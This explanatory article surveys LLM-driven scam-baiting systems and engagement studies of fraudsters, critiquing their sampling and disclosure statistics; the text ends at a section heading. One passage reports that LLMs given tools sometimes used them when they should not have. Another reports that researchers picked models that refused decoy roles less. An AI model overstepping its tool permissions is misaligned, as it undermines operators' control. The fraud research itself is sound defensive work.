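# Automated engagement with live adversaries as a way to measure deception: from scam-baiting to probing deployed AI agents

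## What does it mean to study deceivers by talking to them?

Automated engagement with live adversaries is a research method in which software talks with someone who is trying to deceive it, while a researcher records what that person does. The method is best developed in the study of online fraud, where a program poses as a possible victim, replies to a real scammer and keeps the conversation going until the scammer asks for money or names an account to pay it into. The newest of these programs run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that generates text in products such as ChatGPT.

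*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes one such conversation, in which an LLM played "Jason", a fictional 53-year-old software engineer. It began on the social network Truth Social, where a stranger complimented Jason on his posts. The stranger claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, asked about Jason's age, job and routine, sent a selfie, and on the fifth day suggested moving to WhatsApp or Telegram. On WhatsApp they discussed meals and exercise until the stranger sent a link to a bitcoin magazine and offered to teach Jason to invest. When Jason mentioned going to bed by eleven, the stranger claimed to keep nearly the same hours. On day 12, after learning that Jason owned an iPhone 12 and a little over $300 in bitcoin, the stranger pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official app store. Jason never installed it, and the researchers ended the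 conversation after 28 days, by which time the stranger claimed to be worried about him.

A survey of victims would miss most of this. Victims can say how much they lost and roughly how, but they are relying on memory, and the only ones who answer are those who have realised they were cheated and are willing to admit it. A spam filter would have had only a friendly greeting to analyse. The transcript records the order and timing of the steps, the personal details the scammer wanted before mentioning money, and the app at the end. Researchers can also experiment by giving the decoy the wrong kind of phone, or a neighbour who got rich on crypto, and seeing what the scammer does next. When Spokoyny and colleagues wrote, they knew of no public or private collection of scam transcripts. The nearest substitute was hobbyists' videos of themselves teasing scammers, which favour scams short enough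 to film. Jason's conversation is a single case that the researchers picked from a pilot as representative, so it is better evidence of how the method works than of what scammers usually do.

### Terms and types of scam

Scam-baiting means posing as a potential victim to keep a scammer talking. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) lists its goals as wasting the attacker's time, disrupting the operation and gathering intelligence. Researchers also borrow the term "honeypot" from computer security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a honeypot as a system designed to attract intruders. In fraud research, the decoy may be a computer, an account or an invented person. A passive honeypot only logs contacts. A telephone version, for example, lets the call ring or hangs up, and records the time and number. A conversational honeypot answers and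 talks with whoever made contact.

The decoy persona is the invented identity that the system presents, including its name, job and photographs. The counterparty is whoever or whatever is on the other side. The word is deliberately neutral because the researcher may not know at first whether a message comes from a criminal, an honest stranger or a program. The information banks often most want from a scammer is the number of a mule account, a bank account that receives stolen money and passes it on.

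The counterparty may also be an AI agent, which is an AI system that can take actions, such as looking up an order or sending an email, as well as produce text. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent for some purpose, such as answering customers. The operator is often a different firm from the developer that built the underlying model.

Three types of scam recur in these studies. The Justice Department's *Mass Marketing Fraud* defines advance-fee fraud as promising the victim a large benefit, such as an inheritance or a lottery prize, that they must first pay a fee to receive. Technical-support scammers claim that something is wrong with the victim's computer, then charge for a sham repair or persuade the victim to grant remote access. Romance-investment scammers, like Jason's, build a friendship or courtship over weeks before an investment comes up. This method is called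 "pig butchering" because the scammer fattens the victim before the slaughter. It emerged in China around 2016, and many of the people typing the messages are themselves trafficking victims held in forced labour.

Reported US losses vary widely by type of fraud. In 2025, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $8.6 billion for investment fraud of all kinds, $2.1 billion for technical and customer support scams, and $929 million for confidence and romance scams. Advance-fee fraud, around which scam-baiting developed, was not among the ten costliest categories.

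### From hobby to software

People baited scammers by hand long before anyone automated the job. The Register's *Nigerian fraudsters* (May 2002) reported on scam-baiting as a new sport with its own websites. The best-known site, 419eater, opened in 2003 and took its number from the section of the Nigerian criminal code that covers advance-fee fraud. Its founder, Mike Berry, wrote to scammers as a priest, a pirate and a scientific researcher. According to Hawaii Public Radio's *'Scam-Baiters' Turn Tables on Would-Be Cons* (2007), he had come to see the site as a way of keeping criminals harmlessly occupied. But some baiters coaxed scammers into humiliating photographs or dangerous journeys, and critics have accused baiters of vigilantism ever since.

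Police forces disagreed about scam-baiting. Schiesel's *The cheque is in the mail, I swear* (June 2004) quoted a South African fraud investigator who said information from baiters had led to seven arrests, while Britain's National Criminal Intelligence Service advised the public never to reply to scammers. One baiter, a winery technician in California, told Schiesel about plans for "auto-baiters", programs that would flood scammers with false leads until they could not tell which were real.

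Lenny is a bot that answers spam phone calls with 16 recordings in the voice of a rambling old man. It has no speech recognition. It waits for 1.55 seconds of silence, plays the next recording, and after the last one goes back to the fifth. Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017) studied 200 recorded calls in *Using chatbots against voice spam* and found that callers stayed on for ten minutes on average. Callers said they were talking to a recording in only 11 of the calls. The average somewhat overstates Lenny's performance, because the owner of the phone server had chosen which calls to publish. In the server's full log of 19,402 calls, 78% lasted less than two minutes, many of them because the caller's dialling machine never connected a human agent.

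Netsafe, New Zealand's online safety organisation, applied the idea to email in November 2017 with Re:Scam. Anyone could forward a scam email to the program, which would keep replying until the scammer gave up. Netsafe (2017) advertised the tool as powerful artificial intelligence, but Siadati and colleagues class it with Lenny as a scripted system because its replies came from fixed templates. They say it moved to LLMs with its second version, which Netsafe launched in 2024.

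A scripted bot like Lenny could keep a telemarketer talking for ten minutes, but it could not have told the beautician which phone it owned, or remembered a week later what it had said. An LLM can do both well enough for this purpose. The system that Siadati and colleagues evaluated used a ChatGPT model to write to 2,638 scammers' email addresses over five months. Jason's conversation came from CHATTERBOX, a system built for exchanges that last weeks.

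### Three aims that pull apart

Most of these projects aim to waste scammers' time, and their makers report success in hours or years wasted. Netsafe's *Cat and mouse game aims to trick scammers* (2024) credits the first Re:Scam with more than a million emails and more than five years of scammers' time. Apate, an Australian company that grew out of research at Macquarie University, claims to have wasted 17 years over 2.5 million conversations, as Lacsina reported in *AI bots waste 17 years of scammers' time* in October 2026. That is under four minutes per conversation. Both totals are the organisations' own, and their significance depends on the assumption that scammers would otherwise have spent that time on real victims.

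The assumption is reasonable for call centres. Sahin and colleagues point out that dialling costs a fraudster almost nothing, so the scarce resource is the human agent who takes over once somebody answers. The assumption is weaker where scammers send their opening messages automatically, and it would fail almost completely against a scammer who left the whole chat to an LLM.

Collecting intelligence is a different aim from wasting scammers' time. It succeeds when it produces information that somebody can act on, such as a mule account, a cryptocurrency wallet address or a fraudulent website. By this measure, a bot that gets an account number in three messages does better than one that chats for a month and gets nothing. CommBank (2025), the Australian bank, describes Apate's bots feeding the information they collect into its scam controls in near real time. Apate sells time-wasting and intelligence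 in one product, which is probably one reason people confuse the two aims.

To measure how scammers behave in general, a researcher needs a known sample and has to treat everyone in it alike. Lenny wasn't designed for science, but it treats callers alike because its lines never change. *Lenny the bot as a resource for sequential analysis* notes that this lets an analyst compare how different callers respond to the same words.

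By contrast, the staff running the system that Siadati and colleagues studied kept revising the prompts during the five months and sometimes wrote replies themselves. That is sensible if the goal is to collect accounts. But if scammers disclosed more in one month than in another, the cause may have been a better prompt rather than a change in the scammers.

### The four parts of an engagement study

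Any study of this kind has to decide how to find counterparties, how to check that they belong in the study, what rules govern the conversation, and what counts as the outcome. *Scambaiter* (Park, Jones and colleagues, 2014) describes an early system for the American classified-ads site Craigslist in which all four decisions are easy to see. In the fraud it studied, a supposed buyer offers a seller more than the asking price, sends a forged notice that the payment has arrived, and urges the seller to ship the goods.

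To find such people, the researchers spent three months in 2013 advertising used goods at slightly more than the price of new ones. Honest buyers had good reason to ignore the advertisements, but scammers who answered in bulk or read carelessly would reply anyway. *Understanding Craigslist Rental Scams* (Park, McCoy and Shi, 2016) instead identified suspicious rental listings and used an automated system to converse with the people behind them. Siadati and colleagues' system wrote to addresses already collected by spam traps and other baiting platforms, while Jason waited on a social network.

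How researchers find scammers determines which scammers their results describe. If they wait to be approached, they hear from scammers who are active that week, but if they write to a list of old addresses, many of those addresses will be inactive. In Siadati and colleagues' data, more than 1,100 addresses never answered, and about half of those were already inactive.

Lenny's calls show why a study of deceivers needs to check which callers are eligible. Of the 200 calls that Sahin and colleagues analysed, 59 were scams, 127 were telemarketing and 14 were fundraising. The scam calls were markedly shorter than the rest, and 89% of them ended with the caller hanging up without a goodbye. The ten-minute average therefore largely reflects how long salespeople stayed on the line.

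The Craigslist study did better. A filter classed 13,215 of the 15,270 opening replies as scams. In case it had misclassified an honest buyer, the researchers watched for real payments and were ready to ship the item or refund the money, but no real payments arrived.

The rules of the conversation set who may make the first move, what the decoy may claim, which steps need a person's approval and when the conversation ends. Some of these rules protect the people involved, but they also determine what researchers can conclude from the transcript. The researcher should count a scammer who raises investment unprompted separately from one who does so just after the decoy has mentioned a neighbour's crypto winnings, because the first is evidence about the scammer and the second is evidence about how scammers respond to an opening.

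Park and colleagues measured outcomes by counting attempts at fraud. After sending 8,048 first replies, they logged 885 conversations with a bogus cheque, as well as 751 forged PayPal emails that they could not always match to a conversation. Later studies tend to report a disclosure rate, the share of engagements in which the scammer reveals payment details. This rate depends heavily on which engagements are included in the denominator. Of the 2,638 addresses in Siadati and colleagues' data, 1,285 produced at least one reply, so leaving out the addresses that never replied makes the rate about twice as high.

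### Two meanings of "AI-enabled deception"

So far the AI has been on the researcher's side, but it can also be on the deceiver's side. "AI-enabled deception" then covers two situations that have little in common.

In one, a criminal uses AI to commit fraud. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to give AI its own section, with 22,364 complaints and losses of nearly $893 million, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The number could well be higher, since victims who never suspected a machine have no reason to report one. Criminals have a motive to switch to AI. Gaetano (2026), in *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*, reported on research into romance scams in which bots persuaded people to install a dubious app 46% of the time, against 18% for humans. The intent to defraud is unchanged here,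 and an account number supplied by a bot still identifies a mule account.

In the other, a lawful business deploys an AI agent to serve customers, sell subscriptions or keep people company, and the agent misleads some of them, which the operator may not know. A researcher can find such agents without bait because they are open to the public, but nothing about them gives reason for suspicion in advance. Deception is also harder to confirm. A scammer's forged payment notice is itself proof, but if an airline's chatbot says that a ticket is refundable, the researcher has to find the fare rules that applied that day before counting the answer as misleading.

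## How does an automated scam-baiting system work?

Getting an LLM to write a plausible reply to a scammer is now easier than building the rest of a scam-baiting system. The system also has to put its decoys where scammers will find them, keep track of what each decoy has said over weeks, continue the conversation when a scammer switches apps, and wait for a person's approval before it does anything risky. CHATTERBOX, the system from the University of California San Diego that played Jason, does all of this. Nearly every part of its design affects which scammers end up in the data and what they reveal.

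### From fake profile to payment request

CHATTERBOX keeps decoy accounts on two social networks, Truth Social and Bluesky, which Spokoyny and colleagues chose because they had seen many scammers there in pilots. Each of the 37 personas has its own accounts, with a short biography and a photograph, and its own residential proxy, a relay that makes its traffic appear to come from a home internet connection. An account with no activity would look odd, and few people would come across it, so the software "seeds" the accounts with activity. Each time it checks an account for messages, there is about a 15% chance that it will also like or repost something popular, follow an account that the network suggests or, on Truth Social, join a group. Over time the persona gains followers and becomes easier to find.

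The software sends no messages at this stage, but it follows people back so that they can write to it privately. Following a suggested account is itself a small approach, so some of the scammers' messages, though unsolicited, may be responses to a follow.

When a stranger writes to one of the personas, a human reviewer screens the message before it goes to the LLM. The triage screen shows the message, the sender's name and picture, and which persona they wrote to, and the reviewer chooses "Ignore" or "Interact". If the reviewer chooses "Interact", they also pick the opener from a short list of stock greetings, such as "Hi, nice to meet you", rather than having the LLM write it. This is quick and doesn't commit the persona to anything.

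From the next turn on, the LLM writes the replies using the conversation so far and a long description of the persona, including birth date, city, family, job history, finances and favourite films. The team combined common names with large cities to avoid impersonating real people, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o fill in the rest. The personas are 17 men and 20 women, aged from their thirties to their seventies.

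The description also specifies how the LLM should behave. The personas are lonely and trusting, open up gradually, write short sentences in imperfect grammar, and adapt their politics to the network they are on. They don't answer trivia questions, presumably because a well-informed answer would suggest a chatbot. These traits suit a study of long confidence scams, but the transcripts only show how scammers treat someone who seems lonely and trusting. Scammers might treat a warier target differently.

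Some instructions fix mistakes the LLM made in the pilots, when it wished people good morning in the evening and talked about weekend plans in the middle of the week. The software now tells the LLM the persona's local time before every reply and has the persona apologise after a long silence. Other AI models turn photographs and voice messages into text so the LLM can respond to them. For a video, they describe only the opening frame.

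The scammer usually suggests a private messaging app eventually. The persona waits until the scammer has listed several apps and given at least one account name or number, then insists on WhatsApp, the only messaging app that CHATTERBOX supports. It may give an excuse, such as having deleted Telegram to save space.

The personas share eight WhatsApp accounts, grouped by first name, so every Alex uses an account called Alex. If a scammer who is already talking to one Alex on WhatsApp asks another Alex to move there, the system halts the second conversation. Personas never give out a phone number. They ask for the scammer's, a reviewer approves the move, and the persona then writes first on WhatsApp to say who it is and where they met. This ensures that the software can match each WhatsApp chat to the earlier conversation it continues.

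Scammers often ask for a selfie, partly to check that they are talking to a real person. The team prepared four for each persona. They took real selfies, masked the faces and had an image generator paint in synthetic ones, which preserved the untidy backgrounds and poor lighting of amateur photographs. Another model then produced the same synthetic face in other poses. People checked that the results looked real and didn't resemble any particular person. Scammers asked for a selfie in 20.1% of conversations, and the system sent one in 9.4%, mostly because it sends pictures only on WhatsApp, where it fulfilled 83.7% of requests.

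When money comes up, the persona plays a keen beginner who would like to start small. It asks exactly where to send the payment, such as a cryptocurrency wallet, a Cash App name or the phone number behind a bank transfer. It then claims to have forgotten a password or deleted an app, so the scammer has to suggest another method, which reveals another account. The persona refuses to pay by gift card because bank and cryptocurrency payments are easier to trace. This collects accounts efficiently, but the number a scammer reveals depends on how many excuses the persona makes, so it is a poor estimate of how many an ordinary victim would see.

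The persona never pays the scammer. A reviewer ends the conversation when it stops producing useful information or when the other person turns out not to be a scammer.

### What the controls do

CHATTERBOX only replies to messages. It never starts a conversation or follows up when the other side stops writing. This rule mainly protects honest people who have reached a decoy by mistake, but it is also good for the data because the scammer sets the pace. Consistent with this, scammers sent 21,096 messages and the decoys sent 10,480, about half as many. The drawback is that some scammers who lost track of a victim might have come back after a reminder, and their conversations appear in the data as short ones.

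The system holds each reply in a queue for a random time before sending it. Instant replies at every hour would reveal that they were automated, as would simultaneous replies from several personas to the same scammer. In *Beyond the Prank* (2026), an interview study of people who bait technical-support scammers, one participant says that scammers "catch on very quickly" to predictable automation.

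A person must also approve the first ten interactions with each new counterparty. The team used this period to catch bad replies and check that the counterparty belonged in the study. If a conversation did not clearly look like a scam, they ended it and did not contact the person again. After the first ten interactions, a reviewer can let the LLM reply on its own, but the conversation returns for review after every ten messages from the scammer, or sooner if a phone number or a request for a selfie appears. The software detects these by simple text matching because the team had found that LLMs given tools for such actions sometimes used them when they should not have.

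At each review the person can approve a suggested reply, ask for new ones, edit one or write something different. The reviews limit how far a conversation can go wrong, but a bad message can still go out between them. Scammers wrote about two messages for each one from a decoy, so about five unreviewed replies would typically go out over ten scammer messages.

### Finding a model that would play the part

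Spokoyny and colleagues first tried OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama 3 70B, and dropped them all. Safety training often made the models refuse to reveal personal details or go along with a scammer's requests, and a decoy has to appear to do both. Their replies were also long and stilted, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. The Llama models also tended to break down into streams of emoticons. For a time the team generated several replies to each message and had a person choose the best, but that took too much work to continue at scale.

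Newer open models followed the instructions more closely, refused less and sounded more natural. The team used DeepSeek-V3 for the first half of the study and Kimi K2 for the second. Even these needed a strict output format. Without one, models sometimes wrote the scammer's next lines as well as their own, or added a note on whether the message was appropriate.

Despite this experience, OpenAI's models may still be suitable. The email platform that Siadati and colleagues studied ran on ChatGPT, and Eder (2025), in *Honeypot LLM*, used GPT-4o as the decoy in conversations with fraudsters across Instagram, Telegram and email. Whether a model refuses probably also depends on how the instructions are worded and how intimate the conversation becomes. Changing models halfway through makes it harder to compare July's conversations with August's.

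### Seven weeks of conversations

The main deployment ran from 7 July to 25 August 2025. In that time, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the team engaged with 568 (12%) of them. The reviewers who triaged the accounts therefore strongly influenced which ones were studied.

The paper's breakdown by platform covers 765 conversations, more than the number of accounts, presumably because one scammer could write to several personas. Conversations averaged 44.3 messages and 7.8 days, but a few very long ones pull the mean up, and about half had fewer than 26 messages. The team also left out conversations with fewer than ten turns, so the averages don't cover exchanges that ended early. The longest conversation lasted 46.3 days, nearly the full seven weeks of the study.

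| Where the conversation took place | Conversations | Median messages |
|---|---|---|
| Bluesky only | 365 | 19 |
| Truth Social only | 146 | 21 |
| Bluesky, then WhatsApp | 136 | 55 |
| Truth Social, then WhatsApp | 118 | 73 |

Scammers asked to change platform in 63.4% of conversations, but only a third moved to WhatsApp. The request came early, although the paper gives two different medians, 11 messages and 24. Just over half of the requests named WhatsApp first, and about a fifth named Telegram.

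Conversations that moved to another app were much longer, but the move may not be the cause, since scammers willing to change apps are probably more committed to begin with. The personas accept only WhatsApp, so scammers who insisted on Telegram could not appear in the bottom two rows of the table.

When scammers gave payment details, they usually did so late in the conversation, at a median of 74 messages in for cryptocurrency addresses and 70 for Cash App accounts. A study that stopped after 20 messages would have missed most of them. Scammers gave cryptocurrency addresses in only 2.9% of conversations and Cash App accounts in 3.7%. Among conversations that moved to WhatsApp, each figure was 7.7%.

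Spokoyny and colleagues also had an LLM label how scammers built trust. It detected flattery, shared interests or other attempts to be liked in 95.7% of conversations, and pressure through scarcity or urgency in only 6.7%. The figure for urgency is low partly because CHATTERBOX does not engage with scams that make immediate demands, such as fake tax debts or computer warnings.

The LLM cost $72.61 for a month. That excludes phones, SIM cards, proxies and, above all, the reviewers' time. Reviewers could have to approve more than 5,000 interactions, at ten for each of 568 counterparties.

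According to Y Combinator's *BeeSafe AI*, a start-up investor's profile of the company, Spokoyny and his co-author Nikolai Vogler now run BeeSafe AI with Ariana Mirian and sell intelligence from such conversations to banks, telecoms firms and government agencies. SC Media's *Talk to the LLM* reported on a conference talk in August 2026 in which Mirian described more than 1,000 conversations from what appears to be a successor to CHATTERBOX. The conversations lasted seven or eight days on average. About two-thirds of the scammers wanted to change platform, typically after some 25 exchanges, and they asked for money after about 60. These figures are close to the paper's, but they are not independent confirmation, because they come from the same group, which now has a commercial interest in the method.

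### Steering the LLM with a state machine

CHATTERBOX gives its LLM one long set of instructions and relies on it to apply the right instruction at the right time. Puppeteer, from the University of Southern California, leaves the LLM less to decide. Charnsethikul, Crotty and colleagues argue in *Puppeteer* that an LLM left to itself can lose track of the information it is meant to obtain, or ask for it so persistently that the scammer realises it is a machine. They use a state machine, a program that tracks which of several defined stages the conversation has reached and picks the next instruction accordingly.

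Suppose Puppeteer's task is to get the scammer's phone number. Each time the scammer sends a message, Puppeteer first checks it for anything in the format of a phone number. If it finds one, the task is complete. A scammer may give only part of an address, so that task has an extra stage in which the decoy asks for the rest.

If the scammer has given nothing, Puppeteer works out what kind of pushback it has met. It distinguishes five kinds: asking for the victim's information, offering help, raising a problem, refusing, and general talk. An LLM estimates how well the latest message fits each kind. Puppeteer then combines these estimates with what it believed before, giving each kind of pushback *s* the weight

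(1 − *m*) × *P*(*s*) + *m* × *I*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability it gave to *s* before the message, *I*(*s*) is the LLM's estimate for the message, and *m* is the highest of the LLM's estimates. Dividing the weights by their total turns them back into probabilities. A message with a clear meaning therefore almost overrides the history, while an ambiguous one changes little.

In the paper's example, the decoy asks for a phone number and the scammer asks for the decoy's number instead. The LLM gives the pushback type "asking for information" a score of 0.88, which raises its probability from 0.19 to 0.67. This is now the most likely type, so Puppeteer adds a suitable instruction, such as to look for an alternative solution, to the prompt for the next reply.

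Puppeteer also mixes requests for information with small talk. It makes at most two requests in a row, unless it has just learned something, in which case it keeps asking. If 12 turns pass without progress, the decoy shares an invented personal detail to encourage the scammer to do the same. If that fails too, it only chats until the scammer leaves.

Charnsethikul and colleagues tested the system on people playing scammers. They recruited participants online, paid them $3 and gave each an invented name, address and phone number. Participants had to get a victim's card details by posing as Amazon customer service or as a company giving away a gift card. Nobody told them that the victim was a bot. For comparison, other participants faced GPT-3.5, the ChatGPT model of the time, with a fixed prompt and no state machine. Each combination of system and story had 22 participants.

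In the Amazon version, 16 of the 22 participants (73%) thought Puppeteer was human, compared with 12 for GPT-3.5 alone. In the gift card version, the numbers were 14 and 8. Puppeteer got an address from 15 of 22 participants (68%) in both versions, while GPT-3.5 got one from 12 in the Amazon version and 8 in the gift card version. The state machine probably helped, but the groups were small and the researchers ran no statistical tests. In the Amazon version, GPT-3.5 obtained nine phone numbers and Puppeteer eight, so their statement that Puppeteer did better on every measure is not quite right.

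The role-play is a reasonable test of whether the mechanism works, but none of the participants were scammers, so the 68% does not predict what real scammers would disclose. A participant lost nothing by giving away an invented address, whereas a scammer who reveals a mule account may lose it. Even so, some participants made up an address against their instructions, and about half of the addresses were incomplete.

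A newer approach lets the LLM work out which tactics to use. *Game of Phones* (Basta, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) treats a scam call as a game in which the scammer gains by obtaining card details and loses by spending time. The decoy sees the results of its 20 most recent games and chooses among ten tactics, such as delaying, asking questions or pretending to be naive. The evidence comes from 300 simulated conversations in which the same LLM played both sides. The best of three models, DeepSeek, kept the simulated scammer talking for 42 turns on average, but the scammer still won 41% of the games, usually by getting the full card details.

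For a researcher, a decoy that learns as it runs has the same drawback as the email platform's changing prompts. Puppeteer's fixed rules avoid this drawback.

### Waiting for scammers or writing to them first

The scammer makes first contact in inbound systems such as CHATTERBOX, while the researcher writes first in outbound systems such as the email platform studied by Siadati and colleagues. On that platform, one of ten invented identities sends the first email. When the scammer answers, an LLM suggests a reply and an operator approves it. For 120 days the operators sent the suggestions unedited, and for 34 days they could edit them. Siadati and colleagues call the longer period "LLM-only", but a person still reviewed every message before it went out.

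The decoy can be far more direct here than on a social network. It often asks outright which bank account to send the money to, presumably because the scammer's original email has already given a reason to pay. In conversations where the scammer revealed an account, this took a median of eight messages, compared with 70 or more for payment details in CHATTERBOX. The type of scam and the directness of the question probably explain most of that gap, so it is not evidence that one system is better at persuading scammers.

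Starting from a list of known addresses makes it likely that each contact is a scammer and lets the researcher choose how many to contact. But the list includes only scammers whom somebody has already caught. An inbound study can also attract unlisted scammers, though it misses those who don't look for victims on the chosen networks and over-represents those drawn to its personas.

In *Anansi*, a study of fake job offers, Pitumpe and Rahmati (2026) collected 7,028 phone numbers, nearly all from public scam reports, and used software to message them over ten months. Only 1,901 replied. Nearly 700 of the numbers were landlines, and about as many belonged to phones that were switched off. The scammers who replied seemed not to notice that they had never written to this "victim", which suggests that they message in bulk and keep no record of whom they have contacted.

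The exception was scammers who begin with a text apparently meant for someone else, such as a question about dinner addressed to "Sarah". Few of them engaged when a decoy wrote to them first. Some had lost their phone numbers by then, but it also makes sense that a scam built on an accidental meeting works badly when the target makes the first move. A study in which decoys make first contact would therefore record few such scammers even if they were common. Like CHATTERBOX, Anansi needs people for the difficult parts. They step in when the LLM's replies sound artificial and set up its visits to the scammers' websites. Contact ends once the scammer has supplied a wallet address.

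Contacting suspected scammers first is harder to justify when no victim has reported them. In *The Imitation Game*, Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched 98 Telegram groups for people selling sexual video chats, a trade they link to blackmail and fraud. Their software found 120 suspected sellers and wrote to 53 of them, posing as a customer. Thirty gave payment details, but any seller would give those to a customer, so the details alone don't show fraud. Because some of these people might not have been committing fraud, the researchers read every message before it went out, which they say kept the study small.

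## What have these studies found, and how good is the evidence?

The email platform that Siadati and colleagues evaluated wrote only to addresses that had already sent scam emails, which makes the account numbers it collected better evidence of fraud. Over five months it started 2,638 engagements, which produced 18,797 messages, and scammers disclosed payment accounts in 466 of the engagements. These disclosures took a median of eight messages and 3.3 days. During the 34 days when operators could edit the LLM's drafts, they sent 69% of them unchanged.

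These numbers are encouraging for anyone who wants to find many mule accounts, but outsiders can't check them because the researchers obtained the messages under a confidentiality agreement. The lead author, Hossein Siadati, works for the fraud-intelligence firm Cybera. Humans also supervised the LLM, even in the "LLM-only" period.

### How one count gives three disclosure rates

The same 466 disclosures give three different disclosure rates, depending on which engagements count.

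| Engagements counted | Number | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every address the platform wrote to | 2,638 | 17.7% |
| All except the addresses counted as silent | 1,468 | 31.7% |
| Only those counted as "matured" | 1,285 | 36.3% |

The 17.7% is the share of addresses on the list that led to a disclosure. Someone with 1,000 similar addresses could expect about 177 disclosures. The rate depends heavily on how old the list is, because inactive addresses count as failures. A newer list would raise the rate without any improvement in the LLM.

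The 36.3% is the chance of a disclosure once a scammer has replied at least once, so it comes closer to measuring how well the conversation works. But it leaves out scammers who read the first email and decided not to answer, perhaps because it looked like bait. A clumsy first email could even raise this rate by putting off all but the most careless scammers.

The headline figure is 31.7%, and it is unclear what it measures. Siadati and colleagues describe it as the rate among matured engagements, which they define as those with at least one reply from the scammer. They count 1,285 of these, but 31.7% is correct only if the denominator is 1,468, the number left after subtracting the 1,170 addresses that they say never answered. They don't explain the other 183 engagements, which are neither silent nor matured.

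All 183 belong to the LLM-only period, and they affect one of the main conclusions. The researchers report a disclosure rate of 30.9% for that period and 34.0% for the period when operators could edit, and infer that human oversight helps a little. But a rate of 30.9% implies 1,074 matured engagements in the LLM-only period, and the researchers count only 891. Using 891 raises the LLM-only rate to 37.3%, which is higher than the rate with editing. When every address is counted, the two periods are nearly equal, at 17.8% and 17.3%. The data therefore give no good reason to think that editing produced more disclosures.

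The researchers also give conflicting counts of successful engagements: 466, 509 and, in one analysis, only 33. The 466 is the most credible, since it matches the rates for both periods. The claim that operators sent 69% of drafts unchanged is less reliable, because a breakdown by size of edit has them changing 58%, which would leave only 42% unchanged. Even the higher figure mostly shows that operators found the drafts good enough to send, not that the drafts were the best available replies.

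Siadati and colleagues also conclude that persistence drives success, because successful engagements averaged 23.4 messages and unsuccessful ones 6.9. However, scammers disclosed the account after an average of 10.3 messages, so more than half of the messages in a typical successful engagement came after the disclosure. The disclosure itself probably caused much of the extra length, since a scammer who has just sent bank details has an obvious reason to keep writing.

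Their finding about response times is more useful. Scammers who later disclosed an account typically replied within 2.4 hours, compared with 6.9 hours for the others. An operator can use this difference to decide which conversations to prioritize, whether or not faster replies lead to disclosure.

### What random assignment adds

Besides the change in who could edit messages, the staff kept changing the prompts, and the platform wrote to different scammers in the two periods. Operators could not edit the opening message in either period, so their edits cannot explain any difference in how often scammers answered it. Scammers answered it 47.8% of the time in the LLM-only period and 51.0% in the period with human oversight. That gap may well be due to chance, but it is as large as the gap in disclosure rates that the researchers attribute to human oversight.

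Random assignment deals with this problem. If chance decides which replies a scammer receives, each group should have about the same mix of keen and half-hearted scammers, so a difference in results too large to be luck must come from the replies. Matthew Edwards of the University of Bristol and his co-authors ran three such experiments, using software that collected reported scam emails and answered them.

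In *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, Chen, Wang and Edwards (2022) wrote to scammers at 877 addresses. One group received stock replies that the researchers had written for different types of scam. The others received replies from one of two versions of GPT-Neo, a small forerunner of today's LLMs. The team trained both versions on emails by human scam-baiters, but first trained one of them on business emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company.

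In *Automatic Scam-Baiting Using ChatGPT*, Bajaj and Edwards (2023) wrote to 819 addresses to test two versions of ChatGPT, and kept the stock replies as a control. They told one version to act dull and gullible, ask questions and keep the conversation going. They gave the other a few examples of human scam-baiting to imitate.

In *Fraudsters target the elderly*, Robinson and Edwards (2024) tested four scripted personas against the same control, with 1,399 emails delivered. One persona is an old woman who mentions her late husband, signs off with kisses and needs her son's help with online banking. Another is a rude man who swears at the scammer and asks why he can't pay the fee himself.

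| Experiment | Replies the scammer received | Scammers who answered | Average answers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Stock replies (control) | 7% | 2.5 |
| | GPT-Neo, scam-baiting emails only | 5% | 2.1 |
| | GPT-Neo, business emails first | 6% | 4.0 |
| Bajaj and Edwards | Stock replies (control) | 27% | 3.8 |
| | ChatGPT with instructions | 34% | 5.4 |
| | ChatGPT with examples | 32% | 3.6 |
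| Robinson and Edwards | Stock replies (control) | 23% | 4.0 |
| | Kind old woman | 23% | 5.5 |
| | Naive youth | 18% | 5.2 |
| | Professional business person | 21% | 5.5 |
| | Rude middle-aged man | 20% | 3.6 |

Chen and colleagues received answers from 130 addresses, but excluded conversations in which the same text was repeated, apparently by an autoresponder. That left 54, too few for random assignment to reliably balance the groups. The GPT-Neo version with business training averaged four answers from scammers per conversation, far more than the others, but two conversations account for more than half of its 68 answers. Without them, its average falls to two, about the same as the others.

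Bajaj and Edwards had 254 usable conversations, and their results are more convincing. ChatGPT with instructions got the most answers and the longest conversations, even though it kept asking questions that the scammer had already answered, because the software showed it only the latest email. The examples seem to have made ChatGPT do worse. But if ChatGPT with instructions and the stock replies were equally likely to get an answer, a gap as large as 34% against 27% would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

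The transcripts also explain some of the failures. ChatGPT sometimes accused the scammer of running a scam, or replied that it was an AI language model and had no WhatsApp account. Some scammers then left. One insisted that AI language models did not exist and told the "victim" to stop playing games.

The control's results may be the most useful in the table. The same stock replies drew answers from 7% of scammers in 2022 and 27% in 2023. Part of the rise comes from a change in filtering, since Bajaj and Edwards checked the suspected autoresponders by hand and put 22 of 54 conversations back. But the overall response rate before filtering more than doubled too, from 15% to 35%. Bajaj and Edwards could not explain this increase but suggest that the season might matter. Without a control, a team comparing a new system's 2023 results with those from 2022 could have credited the system with a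 fourfold improvement it did not cause.

The title of Robinson and Edwards's paper goes further than their evidence. The persona made no detectable difference to whether a scammer answered. The old-woman persona held significantly longer conversations than the control, with a p-value of 0.027, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 3% of the time. But the researchers compared four personas with the control, which made it more likely that at least one would show such a gap by chance. A common correction for this would require a p-value below 0.0125, which this result does not meet.

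The old woman also differs from the control in more than age. She is kind, widowed, short of money and bad with computers, and her script follows the stages of the scam, while the control picks its replies at random from a set for that type of scam. Conversations with the business person, whose script has the same structure as hers, had almost exactly the same average length as hers. The experiment is decent evidence that a well-planned script keeps scammers writing, but it only weakly supports the claim that they prefer the elderly.

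### What experienced baiters know

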